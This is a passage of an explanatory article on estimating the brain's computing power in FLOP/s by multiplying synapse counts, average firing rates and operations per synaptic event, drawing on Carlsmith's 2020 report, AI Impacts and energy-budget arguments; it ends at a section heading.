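# Estimating the brain's computing power from synapse counts and firing rates

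## What does the estimate multiply, and what question does it answer?

Estimates of the human brain's computing power give the number of arithmetic operations per second a machine would have to perform to match what a brain does. The most common method multiplies the number of connections between brain cells by the average rate at which signals arrive at each connection and by the number of operations each arrival requires. It then adds the operations needed to work out when the cells send signals of their own. Most published results fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, a ten-thousandfold range.

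Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives the method its fullest treatment. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to forecast when AI systems would match people at various tasks. His colleague Ajeya Cotra needed brain-based figures for a study of what training such systems might take. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists, and published notes of the conversations. He warned that the experts were not a representative sample and that the way he found them may have favoured people who lean towards low figures. He calls multiplying synapses by spikes a "mechanistic" method, and he gave it more weight than three other methods: scaling up from a brain region whose work machines can already approximate, setting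 a ceiling from the brain's energy supply, and inferring computation from the brain's capacity to move information.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. The human brain has about 86 billion of them, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). Branching extensions called dendrites bring signals into the cell, and a single long fibre called the axon carries signals out. The axon splits near its end into many branches. A synapse is the place where one of those branches meets another cell, usually on a dendrite. At most synapses, a very thin gap separates the two cells.

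A neuron's membrane keeps different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside the cell, which produces a resting voltage of around −70 millivolts. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold near −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the synapses. There it can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap to the receiving cell and shifts its voltage. Release is partly a matter of chance, but the estimate counts each spike arriving at a synapse as one synaptic event, whether or not any neurotransmitter is released.

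Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving cell and in whether they push it towards firing or hold it back. Modellers summarise both in one number per synapse, the synaptic weight, which stands for the expected size and direction of the voltage change. Weights change with experience, and much of what neuroscientists call learning consists of these changes. Alan Woodruff's *What is a neuron?* gives the rule for firing in its simplest form, which is that the sum of the inputs to the dendrites determines whether the neuron fires. This resembles arithmetic, in that each synaptic event adds a weight to a running total and the cell fires when the total is high enough.

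### Floating point operations

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point form, which resembles scientific notation in having a sign, some significant digits and an exponent. One floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Definitions vary slightly; the EU's AI Act, for example, also counts assignments, which only store a value (European Commission, *Article 3*).

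FLOPs measure an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures a rate. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), the short version of Carlsmith's study, gives an example. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOPs to classify one picture, so it needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second, which is roughly as fast as people can recognise them.

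A FLOP also has a precision, which is the number of binary digits (bits) the computer uses for each number. The traditional standard is 32 bits. With 16 bits, in the usual format, the next number above 1 that the computer can represent is 1 + 1/1024, which is coarse for physics but often good enough for neural networks. Fewer bits mean simpler circuits and more operations per second. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Derek Shiller, 2026) lists peak speeds for Nvidia's B200, an AI chip: 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1.8 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers. A FLOP/s figure that doesn't state the precision can therefore be off by a factor of four for the same chip.

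Synapses do not seem to need much precision. Carlsmith cites a 2015 study by Thomas Bartol and colleagues that put the information in a synapse's strength at 4.7 bits or more, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. He also cites work that suggests as few as two strengths. He guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough.

### The formula

The whole estimate fits on one line:

C = S·r·(c + l) + N·k/Δt

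| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| C | Computing power of the model | FLOP/s |
| S | Number of synapses, usually 10^14 to 10^15 | count |
| r | Average number of spikes reaching a synapse per second | hertz (Hz) |
| c | Cost of computing the immediate effect of one synaptic event | FLOPs |
| l | Extra cost per synaptic event of computing changes in synaptic strength | FLOPs |
| N | Number of neurons, about 10^11 | count |
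| k | Cost of updating one neuron once | FLOPs |
| Δt | Simulated time between two updates, often 1 millisecond | seconds |

The product S·r is the number of synaptic events in the whole brain each second. Multiplying it by c gives the computation needed to pass signals across synapses, and multiplying it by l gives the computation needed for learning. The last term covers the neurons. A program has to check at regular intervals whether each neuron's voltage has reached the threshold, and 1/Δt is the number of checks per second.

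For the simplest case, take 10^14 synapses, one spike per second at each, and one FLOP per event, since adding a weight to a total is a single addition. Leave out learning and the neuron term. Then

C = 10^14 synapses × 1 Hz × 1 FLOP = 10^14 FLOP/s.

Older estimates use the same method with different inputs. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 synaptic operations per second. Because the synaptic part is a product, a tenfold error in S or r causes a tenfold error in that part of the result.

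The neuron term equals the synapse term in the simple case, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand to one or more. With 10^11 neurons, one FLOP per update and an update every millisecond, the neuron term is 10^11 × 1 / 0.001 = 10^14 FLOP/s. The two terms are equal because each neuron is updated a thousand times a second, while each synapse receives one spike a second.

The rate r is an average over synapses, and it equals the average firing rate of neurons only if busy neurons have no more outgoing synapses than quiet ones. Most estimates implicitly assume this.

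### Enough, minimum and equivalent

A result of 10^14 FLOP/s is a claim about a machine, though it is easy to misread as a measurement of the brain. Carlsmith looks for a number F such that a computer with F FLOP/s could perform any task the human brain can perform. He treats a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading the description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, producing code that solves it, or writing, within a week, a review of a *Nature* submission as good as an average referee's. It does not matter what goes on inside the machine or whether it is conscious.

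Much depends on two assumptions. One is that somebody has the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. The other is that memory and data transfer keep pace with the arithmetic, so that the processing units are never idle. On real machines they often are, so the estimate alone can't establish that a particular computer could do the job.

Carlsmith uses a bridge analogy to explain the kind of answer he is after. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a brick bridge across a river, but the only bridge you can study is an old steel one. You could try to work out how many bricks it takes to do what a given amount of steel does, and you might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough. You would still not know the smallest number that could span the river, because a better design might use far fewer, and the 100,000 would not be a count of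 anything in the old bridge.

If the reasoning holds, the estimate gives an amount of computing power that is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and the true minimum is at or below it. How far below depends on how efficient algorithms can be, which is hard to learn from neurons and synapses. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, expected the gap to be small for at least some tasks, ones that the brain performs in close to the most efficient way possible and that take up most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this idea. He notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary, and he words his conclusions accordingly. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the tasks require more than 10^21.

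Brains do not use floating point arithmetic, as Shiller notes, so any figure in FLOP/s is a rough translation rather than a count of operations the brain literally performs. A synaptic event is a cascade of molecules, and the single addition in the simple case is what a programmer would write to stand in for it.

People nonetheless speak of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain, a phrase for which Carlsmith found no agreed meaning. It might refer to the least computation that could perform the brain's tasks by any means, or by means that resemble the brain's. It might refer to the computation used by a system that human engineers could actually find or train. Or it might rest on a looser analogy with a computer's rated speed. Requiring resemblance to the brain sounds the most natural but is perhaps the hardest to define. Carlsmith gives the example of asking how many FLOP/s it would take to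 play the video game Donkey Kong the way a 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, does. One could copy every transistor, copy only the logic gates, or keep the overall architecture and redesign the circuits that add. Each choice gives a different number, and no fact about the chip determines which is right.

People can still use a brain as a unit of computing power if they say they are doing so. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing resources of whole civilisations, sets one brain at 10^16 FLOP/s and describes "brain-equivalents" as a reference unit. It does not claim that this much digital computing would reproduce a human mind.

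### Why count signals between cells

The formula has terms for spikes, synapses and neurons, but none for the proteins and ion channels that make them up. This choice of detail matters more than any number put into the formula, because without a rule for where to stop, the method can produce almost any answer. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at many levels of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10^43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. Even the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible required 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

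Carlsmith models the brain only down to the level of signals between cells, an idea he credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The brain acts on the world only through the signals its cells send to one another and to muscles and glands, so a process inside a neuron can affect performance only if it eventually changes what that neuron sends out. A model that responds to the same incoming signals with the same outgoing signals will fill the neuron's role, however much internal chemistry it leaves out. If every relevant cell were replaced with such a model, the whole system should perform the same tasks.

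This seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't show how much computation the replacement would need. A neuron's output might be a simple sum of its inputs, or it might take an enormous calculation to reproduce. Nobody has fully measured how the output depends on the inputs, because neuroscientists can't record from all of a neuron's synapses at once or stimulate them all at will. The estimate therefore depends heavily on where one places the burden of proof. Some of Carlsmith's experts started with simple models that have had some success and wanted evidence before adding anything, while others started with the cell's full complexity and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. The second group could point to *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide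 range of situations.

The brain also signals in ways other than spikes at chemical synapses. Neurons release other chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, some cells pass current directly to their neighbours, and non-neuronal cells called glia seem to take part. Carlsmith's version of the formula has a separate term for these mechanisms, which the formula above omits. He guesses that they would not add much to the total, because most are slower, less precisely targeted or rarer than spikes, and because computational neuroscientists tend to treat them as secondary. He concedes that neuroscientists may do this partly because of outdated assumptions and the limits of laboratory instruments.

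The estimate could also be too high. Carlsmith tried the same style of reasoning on a machine whose capacity is known, the V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the chip's actual capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Because synapses are not transistors, the example gives no way to correct the figure for the brain. But it does show that even a careful count of synaptic events could far exceed what the brain's tasks require. The same count could just as well be too low if the simple model of a synapse leaves out something essential.

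## How many synapses are there, and how often does each receive a spike?

Nobody can count the synaptic events in a living human brain, so researchers estimate their rate by multiplying the number of synapses, S, by a firing rate, r. Values of S come from dead tissue, and values of r come from recordings or from the brain's energy use. S is uncertain by about a factor of ten. Published values of r range from 0.1 to 200 Hz, though the high ones can't be right.

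### From neurons to synapses

Synapses are 200 to 500 nanometres across, so they are visible only under an electron microscope, and they begin to decay shortly after death. Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, called that decay the main obstacle to counting them. Many researchers therefore estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons, which are easier to count, by a typical number of synapses per neuron.

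The standard neuron count comes from Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, who reported in 2009 that the adult male brain has 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons. They broke brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained a protein that marks most neurons, and counted the marked nuclei in small samples. Their figure replaced 100 billion, a round number with no clear study behind it. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that the figure rests on four brains, and that the ± 8.1 billion describes how much those four differed. The 95% confidence interval for the average male brain is wider, from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five elderly women and got 62 to 72 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. Roberto Lent, who led the second team, nonetheless defended the standard figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025).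 The dispute matters little for estimating computing power, because the lowest and highest counts differ by a factor of about 1.5 and most estimators round the neuron count to 10^11 anyway.

The number of synapses per neuron is much less certain. A standard neuroscience textbook by Eric Kandel and colleagues gives 1,000 to 10,000, and multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The usual tenfold range for S therefore comes mostly from the textbook's range for a typical neuron, not from synapse counts that differ tenfold.

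This multiplication can go wrong in two ways. The first is to use a per-neuron figure that includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, which counts every synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves its product to correct for this. The second is to apply an average from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to neurons elsewhere. A 2005 article by David Drachman gives about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 in total. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* quotes a Wikipedia article that cited Drachman but applied the figure of 7,000 to all 10^11 neurons in the brain, which comes to 7 × 10^14. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and AI Impacts thought it unlikely that the cortical average holds for the whole brain.

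Direct counts avoid both problems. Researchers count the synapses in small samples of cortex under an electron microscope and scale up by the volume of the cortex. In 2001, Tang and colleagues did this for five young men and found an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, with a spread of 17% between brains. Pakkenberg's group arrived at about 150 trillion. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used older density measurements of about 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Multiplied by his figure of 475,000 cubic millimetres for the volume of the cortex, that gives 330 trillion synapses, or 17,500 per neuron, which is twice Tang's total.

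*Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 30,000 synapses on each pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type, in the upper layers of human cortex. If all 16 billion cortical neurons had that many, the cortex alone would hold about 5 × 10^14 synapses, but these cells are only one type among several. The same paper cites a measurement from human temporal cortex in which connected pairs of excitatory neurons shared four synaptic contacts on average. At that average, a neuron with 30,000 synapses would have about 7,500 partners, so counting connected pairs instead of synapses would give a total one quarter as large.

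AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain, which fits the direct counts. The lower half of the usual range has better evidence. A total of 10^15 would require an average of nearly 12,000 synapses per neuron across all 86 billion neurons, including those in the cerebellum.

### Older rates and silent cells

Carlsmith's survey shows how much earlier estimates have depended on r. Merkle, in the calculation described earlier, assumed 10 Hz. Nick Bostrom assumed 100 Hz in 1998, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second for each connection in 1999. The physicist Max Tegmark used 1 Hz in 2017.

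| Estimate | S | r (Hz) | S·r (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 | 0.1–2 | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 10^13 to 10^15 |

A rate of 100 Hz is close to what a neuron can reach in a burst. After each spike, a neuron cannot fire again for 1 or 2 milliseconds and fires less easily for another few, which limits its maximum rate to between 250 and 1,000 Hz. In slices of human cortex, some fast-firing cells have reached 338 Hz. But the maximum rate is weak evidence about the average. AI Impacts looked for the origin of popular figures between 1 and 200 Hz and found that they came without references.

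Recordings from living brains give lower numbers. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, neurons in human cortex and hippocampus often average 0.5 to 4 Hz at baseline, and some cortical cells reach 10 to 20 Hz during a task. Most of these recordings come from patients with electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10 Hz.

Even these figures are probably too high, because they leave out cells that stay silent throughout a recording session. An electrode picks up voltage changes from many cells around its tip, and the experimenter identifies each cell by its spikes. If one cell in ten fires at 4 Hz and the rest almost never fire, the experimenter will report a mean of 4 Hz, while the true mean is about 0.4 Hz. Many experimenters also keep only the cells that respond to whatever they are showing the animal.

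In 2005, Shy Shoham and colleagues estimated how many cells electrode recordings miss. They reviewed studies of several brain regions, considered which cells an electrode should be able to detect, and concluded that at least 90% are silent, meaning that they go undetected. Another team that year used both optical and electrical recording in rat cortex and found single neurons firing less than once every ten seconds. AI Impacts therefore divided some published averages by ten, which lowered the range for cells in the visual areas of cats and macaques from roughly 3 to 18 Hz to 0.3 to 1.8 Hz.

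This correction is rough. Shoham and colleagues warned that the silent fraction may vary widely between regions and named exceptions, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, which are active. Dividing every average by ten also assumes that all recordings are equally biased, which they surely are not. An estimate of r that doesn't depend on finding cells would be better.

### Lennie's energy argument

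Lennie made such an estimate by working out how many spikes the cortex's energy supply can support. After each spike, molecular pumps move charged atoms back across the membrane. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the energy cells use. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin had calculated how much energy a spike uses in rat neurons. Lennie scaled their figures up to human neurons, assuming that human axons and dendrites are 2.5 times as long.

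He estimates that one spike in a human cortical neuron uses about 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules. Reversing the voltage changes in the receiving cells takes roughly half of these, 1.2 × 10^9, assuming that half of the neuron's 17,500 synapses release neurotransmitter. Carrying the spike through the neuron itself, mostly along the axon, takes another 9.2 × 10^8. Releasing and recycling the neurotransmitter takes the remaining 2 × 10^8. At 10^-19 joules per molecule, the round figure in Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), a spike uses 2.4 × 10^-10 joules.

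Lennie estimated the energy supply from brain scans, which show that each gram of resting cortex burns about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. Each glucose molecule yields about 30 molecules of ATP, and the cortex weighs about 475 grams. Experiments in which a drug shuts down the pumps suggest that they account for half of all energy use. Most of that half maintains the resting voltage of neurons and glia, which takes energy whether or not the neurons fire. The table converts his per-minute figures to seconds and watts.

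| Quantity | ATP molecules per second | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Total supply of the cortex | 5.7 × 10^19 | 5.7 |
| Used by the pumps | 2.8 × 10^19 | 2.8 |
| Used by the pumps for resting voltages | 2.2 × 10^19 | 2.2 |
| Left over for spikes | 6.5 × 10^18 | 0.65 |

Lennie then divided what is left by the pumps' share of the cost of a spike, 2.2 × 10^9 ATP, and by 1.9 × 10^10 cortical neurons:

r = 6.5 × 10^18 / (2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 Hz.

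That is one spike per neuron every six seconds. The switch from 2.4 to 2.2 × 10^9 is probably deliberate, since the difference matches the energy used to handle neurotransmitter, which isn't part of the energy the pumps use. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) treats the switch as a small error.

The subtraction is the weak point because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either one changes the answer a lot. If the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the rate would fall to 0.02 Hz, and at 60% it would rise to 0.30 Hz. With the highest glucose measurement in the literature, 0.60 micromoles, the rate would be 0.51 Hz. Other inputs matter less. For example, assuming that 80% of synapses release neurotransmitter instead of half lowers the rate only to 0.12 Hz.

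Lennie also combined several assumptions that push the rate up. He assumed that only a quarter of synapses release neurotransmitter, a quarter of the axons have an insulating sheath that reduces the energy each spike needs, the fibres are 25% thicker than in rodents, glucose use is 0.50 micromoles, and the pumps take 60% of the energy. The result was 0.94 Hz. He considered these values relatively extreme, which is why Carlsmith uses 1 Hz as his upper limit.

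The brain's energy supply limits how fast cortical neurons can fire on average. One extra spike per second in every cortical neuron would use about 4.6 × 10^19 ATP molecules a second, or four fifths of what the cortex uses in total. The whole brain uses about 1.3 × 10^20 a second. If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 Hz, the cortex alone would use more than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 Hz it would use more than the whole body, which rules out Kurzweil's figure of 200 Hz.

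This limit still applies when the brain is working hard, because its total energy use rises little. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes an analysis by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar, who found that a brain working on a task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. Energy use varies more in single regions. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a flickering pattern, and Lennie calculated that this increase would support an average firing rate of 0.80 Hz there if the neurons were silent beforehand.

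Sandberg gives a higher limit, 3.1 spikes per second per neuron, above which the brain would exceed its normal energy use. This is not independent evidence, because Lennie's paper gives the same number as the counterpart of its 1.8 Hz limit under assumptions in which each spike uses less energy. Both limits also assume that the cortex uses all of the brain's energy, so the true average should be well below either.

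Lennie's figures cover only the cortex. To get a whole-brain rate, AI Impacts assumed that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. If the cortex has 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy, a cortical rate of 0.16 Hz implies 0.29 Hz for the whole brain, and a cortical rate of 1 Hz implies 1.8 Hz. AI Impacts combined these rates with the corrected recordings to get its range of 0.1 to 2 Hz. However, the two percentages rest on different estimates of the cortex's volume. The 44% comes from Lennie, who put the cortex at about 37% of the brain, while the 80% comes from a measurement that put the cortex's volume about twice as high. Using 37% instead of 80% gives whole-brain rates of 0.13 and 0.84 Hz, which are closer to Carlsmith's range than to AI Impacts'.

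### Energy budgets since 2003

Neuroscientists have since revised the rat energy budget that Lennie used. Attwell and Laughlin based part of it on squid giant axons, in which opposing currents overlap and waste energy, so they assumed four times the theoretical minimum flow of sodium. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, measurements in neurons show a flow only 25% above that minimum. Putting this figure into Lennie's calculation cuts the energy a spike needs to travel through the neuron by about two thirds. But that was less than half of the total energy used per spike, so the average firing rate rises only from 0.16 to a little over 0.2 Hz.

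Other revisions lower the estimated firing rate. According to the same review, earlier energy budgets may have underestimated the energy used for recycling at synapses. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* argues that both early budgets assumed that too few synapses release neurotransmitter, and so underestimated how much energy synapses use relative to spikes. This criticism fits the rat budget better than Lennie's, in which the voltage changes at synapses already use the most energy. Where it applies, each spike takes more energy, so the brain's energy supply can support fewer spikes.

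Estimates disagree more seriously about how much of the brain's energy goes to signalling. Lennie's figure for spikes was 13%. *The restless brain* attributes 60 to 80% of the brain's energy use to processes that spikes set off, though it advises caution about the basis for that estimate. *Constancy and trade-offs* cites a study of rats and humans in which signalling used about four times as much energy as everything else, or about 80% of the total. If 80% of the cortex's energy supply went to spikes, at Lennie's figure of 2.4 × 10^9 ATP per spike, the average rate would be 1.0 Hz. Assuming the lower energy use for sodium flow as well, it would be about 1.3 Hz.

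Comparisons between species lead to similar numbers. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Human cortical neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than those of rats, so each spike uses more energy. Since the energy available to each neuron is much the same, human neurons must fire less often. *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (2025) cites average rates for excitatory cortical neurons in awake, resting animals of about 4.3 Hz in rats and 1.15 Hz in humans. It also cites a rule that the average rate is inversely proportional to the volume of grey matter raised to the power 0.15, so a brain with a thousand times the grey matter would have about a third of the rate.

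A cortical average near 1 Hz therefore looks more plausible now than it did in 2003, when Lennie could reach 0.94 Hz only by making several generous assumptions at once. The newer work still doesn't support an average of 10 Hz. By Lennie's estimate of the energy each spike uses, the average would be only 1.2 Hz even if the cortex used all of its energy for spikes and none for resting voltages or upkeep.

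### Why the average has to be over synapses

All of these rates are averages over neurons, whereas the formula needs the average over synapses. If neuron i fires at rate f_i and has n_i outgoing synapses, then

r = Σ n_i f_i / Σ n_i,

so a neuron with many outgoing synapses counts for more. Take ten neurons, nine of which fire at 0.1 Hz and one at 5 Hz. Their plain mean is 0.59 Hz. Now give each quiet neuron 5,000 outgoing synapses and the busy one 15,000. The quiet neurons cause 4,500 synaptic events a second and the busy one causes 75,000. Dividing the total by 60,000 synapses gives r = 1.3 Hz, more than twice the plain mean. If the busy neuron has only 1,000 synapses, the total is 9,500 events over 46,000 synapses, and r is 0.21 Hz, about a third of the plain mean.

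AI Impacts noted the problem in its 2015 estimate, assumed that the two averages were similar, and suggested that someone look into it. There is a weak reason to expect neurons with many synapses to fire less often, which is that each of their spikes uses more energy. If so, the usual method overstates r. The example suggests an error of a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the range of firing rates but similar to the disagreement over the number of synapses in the cortex.

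### What the energy supply allows for S and r together

Estimators usually choose the synapse count S and the spike rate r separately, then multiply the highest values to get the top of the range. But synapses and spikes draw on the same energy supply. Carlsmith mentions in a note that 10,000 synapses per neuron may be incompatible with the higher firing rates, and Lennie's figures allow a rough check of this.

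In his budget, the receiving cells' voltage changes and neurotransmitter handling together use about 1.4 × 10^9 ATP per spike. A spike reaches 17,500 synapses, so each synaptic event uses an average of 8 × 10^4 ATP, counting failed releases. The whole brain has about 1.3 × 10^20 ATP available per second. So 10^14 synaptic events a second would use about 6% of its energy and 10^15 would use about 60%, leaving the rest for axons, resting voltages and the upkeep of every cell. Merkle's 10^16 would need six times the entire supply.

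Energy use also provides some evidence against the highest synapse counts by themselves. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) found that energy use and synapse density both rise and fall as mammals grow up, but the energy per synapse stays nearly constant within a species and region. In primate cortex, it is 1.6 to 2.8 × 10^5 ATP molecules per second. At that rate, 10^15 synapses would need 1.2 to 2.2 times as much energy as the whole human brain uses. Synapses outside the cortex may use less energy, so this isn't conclusive, but like the direct counts, it suggests that 10^15 is too high.

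Carlsmith's inputs, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 Hz, give S·r = 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. The top of that range assumes both the highest synapse count and the highest rate, a combination the brain's energy supply can barely support, if at all. The bottom assumes a rate below Lennie's best estimate. Using 2 × 10^14 synapses and a rate of 0.2 to 1 Hz gives 4 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 events per second.

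## How many operations does one spike at one synapse require?

Converting synaptic events per second into FLOP/s requires a value for c, the number of floating-point operations per event. Carlsmith uses a range of 1 to 100, which rests mostly on judgement. His ranges for S and r are based on measurements and each span only a factor of ten.

### The case for one addition

The simplest version of the estimate sets c at 1, counting only the addition of a synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. One addition is enough because a neuron's spikes are all about the same size. Some estimates describe the step as multiplying the weight by the incoming signal, but the multiplication is unnecessary because the signal is 1 when a spike arrives and 0 when none does.

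Shaul Druckmann, a Stanford neurobiologist, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann, September 5, 2019* that most people make this assumption when they set learning aside. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory is one of them. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*, he multiplies 10^10 cortical neurons by 10^3 connections each and one spike per second to get 10^13 FLOP/s, which implies one FLOP per spike at each synapse (c = 1). He thinks the timing of spikes matters but the details of how each synapse's channels open and close do not.

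Artificial neural networks usually work with something closer to firing rates. The program multiplies each unit's output by the weight of the connection and adds the product to the receiving unit's total, which takes two FLOPs per connection. However, one rate can stand for several spikes. If a neuron fires at 20 Hz and the program uses its average rate over 200 milliseconds, one multiplication and one addition replace four separate additions, which works out to half a FLOP per spike.

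The saving disappears at the brain's average firing rates. At 1 Hz, a 200-millisecond window usually contains no spike, and a program that did the multiplication anyway would use ten FLOPs per spike. To use less computation than one addition per spike, the window would have to contain more than two spikes on average. At 1 Hz, that takes more than two seconds, which is much longer than people need to recognise a picture. Rate models can therefore save computation for cells that fire often, or where one rate represents a whole group of neurons, but they don't give a general reason to set c below 1.

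### How precise the numbers have to be

The Bartol figure of at least 4.7 bits per synapse depends on a fairly lenient test, in which two strengths count as different when the gap between them is as large as the noise. With that gap, an ideal observer could correctly place a strength above or below a threshold 69% of the time. The figure of two strengths, or one bit, comes from a 2013 paper by Lahiri and Ganguli, who also cited an experiment on the hippocampus in which individual synapses changed strength in small increments instead of switching between two values.

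The running total needs slightly more precision than the weights. In 1999, Christof Koch doubted that noise allows more than about 100 distinguishable values of a neuron's voltage, which is 6 to 7 bits. All these figures fit within the 8 bits that Carlsmith considers adequate, though not by much. Eight bits give 256 levels. If those levels cover the 15 millivolts between resting voltage and threshold, each is about 0.06 millivolts wide, and any input smaller than half of that would round to zero. AI chips avoid this problem by storing weights with few bits and totals with more.

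Nvidia's B200 chip becomes about twice as fast with each halving of precision from 16 bits to 4. If the same held from 32 bits to 8, one standard FLOP would use as much of a chip's capacity as four 8-bit operations, so c = 100 in 8-bit operations would amount to 25 standard FLOPs. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, similarly called 100 full-precision FLOPs per spike pretty pessimistic but thought 1 to 100 low-precision ones sounded about right.

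### When the synapse fails

Many spikes have no effect on the receiving cell because the synapse releases no neurotransmitter. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts this failure rate at about half for most synapses. Neurotransmitter is stored in packets called vesicles, and each vesicle that is ready for release has some probability p of emptying when a spike arrives. With N ready vesicles, the number released follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that none is released is (1 − p)^N. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites data from hippocampus and neocortex in which the chance of no release is 0.3 to 0.4 even with as many as ten release sites. With ten sites, that implies a p of about 0.1 at each, since 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

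The model that takes the least computation ignores the randomness of vesicle release and uses the average effect. The programmer multiplies each weight by its release probability once, in advance, so c stays at 1. A model can instead draw a random number for every spike. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano estimated that drawing the number of vesicles released at a synapse with ten of them, at 8 bits of precision, would take about as much energy as one FLOP. That would raise c from 1 to about 2.

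A third option is to add the noise after summing. With N = 10 and p = 0.1, a synapse releases one vesicle per spike on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95, almost as large as the mean. Over 200 such events of equal weight, the total averages 200 with a standard deviation of about 13, or 7%. One random draw per neuron at each time step could reproduce most of that spread without adding any operations per spike.

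This assumes that the failures are just noise. There is some reason to think so, because reliable synapses use more energy. In the binomial model in *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, a synapse can make its effect less variable only with more vesicles or a higher release probability, and the paper treats greater reliability as requiring more energy. The brain makes connections reliable where necessary by giving them many release sites. Chris Eliasmith of the University of Waterloo, who builds large brain simulations, reports in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* that nearly everything in his models also works with random synapses, but requires more of them. He leaves the randomness out because ordinary computers are deterministic.

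But release probability also depends on how recently the synapse was active, a short-lived form of plasticity. Pearlmutter did not know how many FLOPs this would add but guessed not many, since a synapse probably stores very little information about its past. Erik De Schutter, another expert Carlsmith consulted, thought it was an open question whether the brain controls release in ways that a simple distribution would miss.

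### The time course of the response

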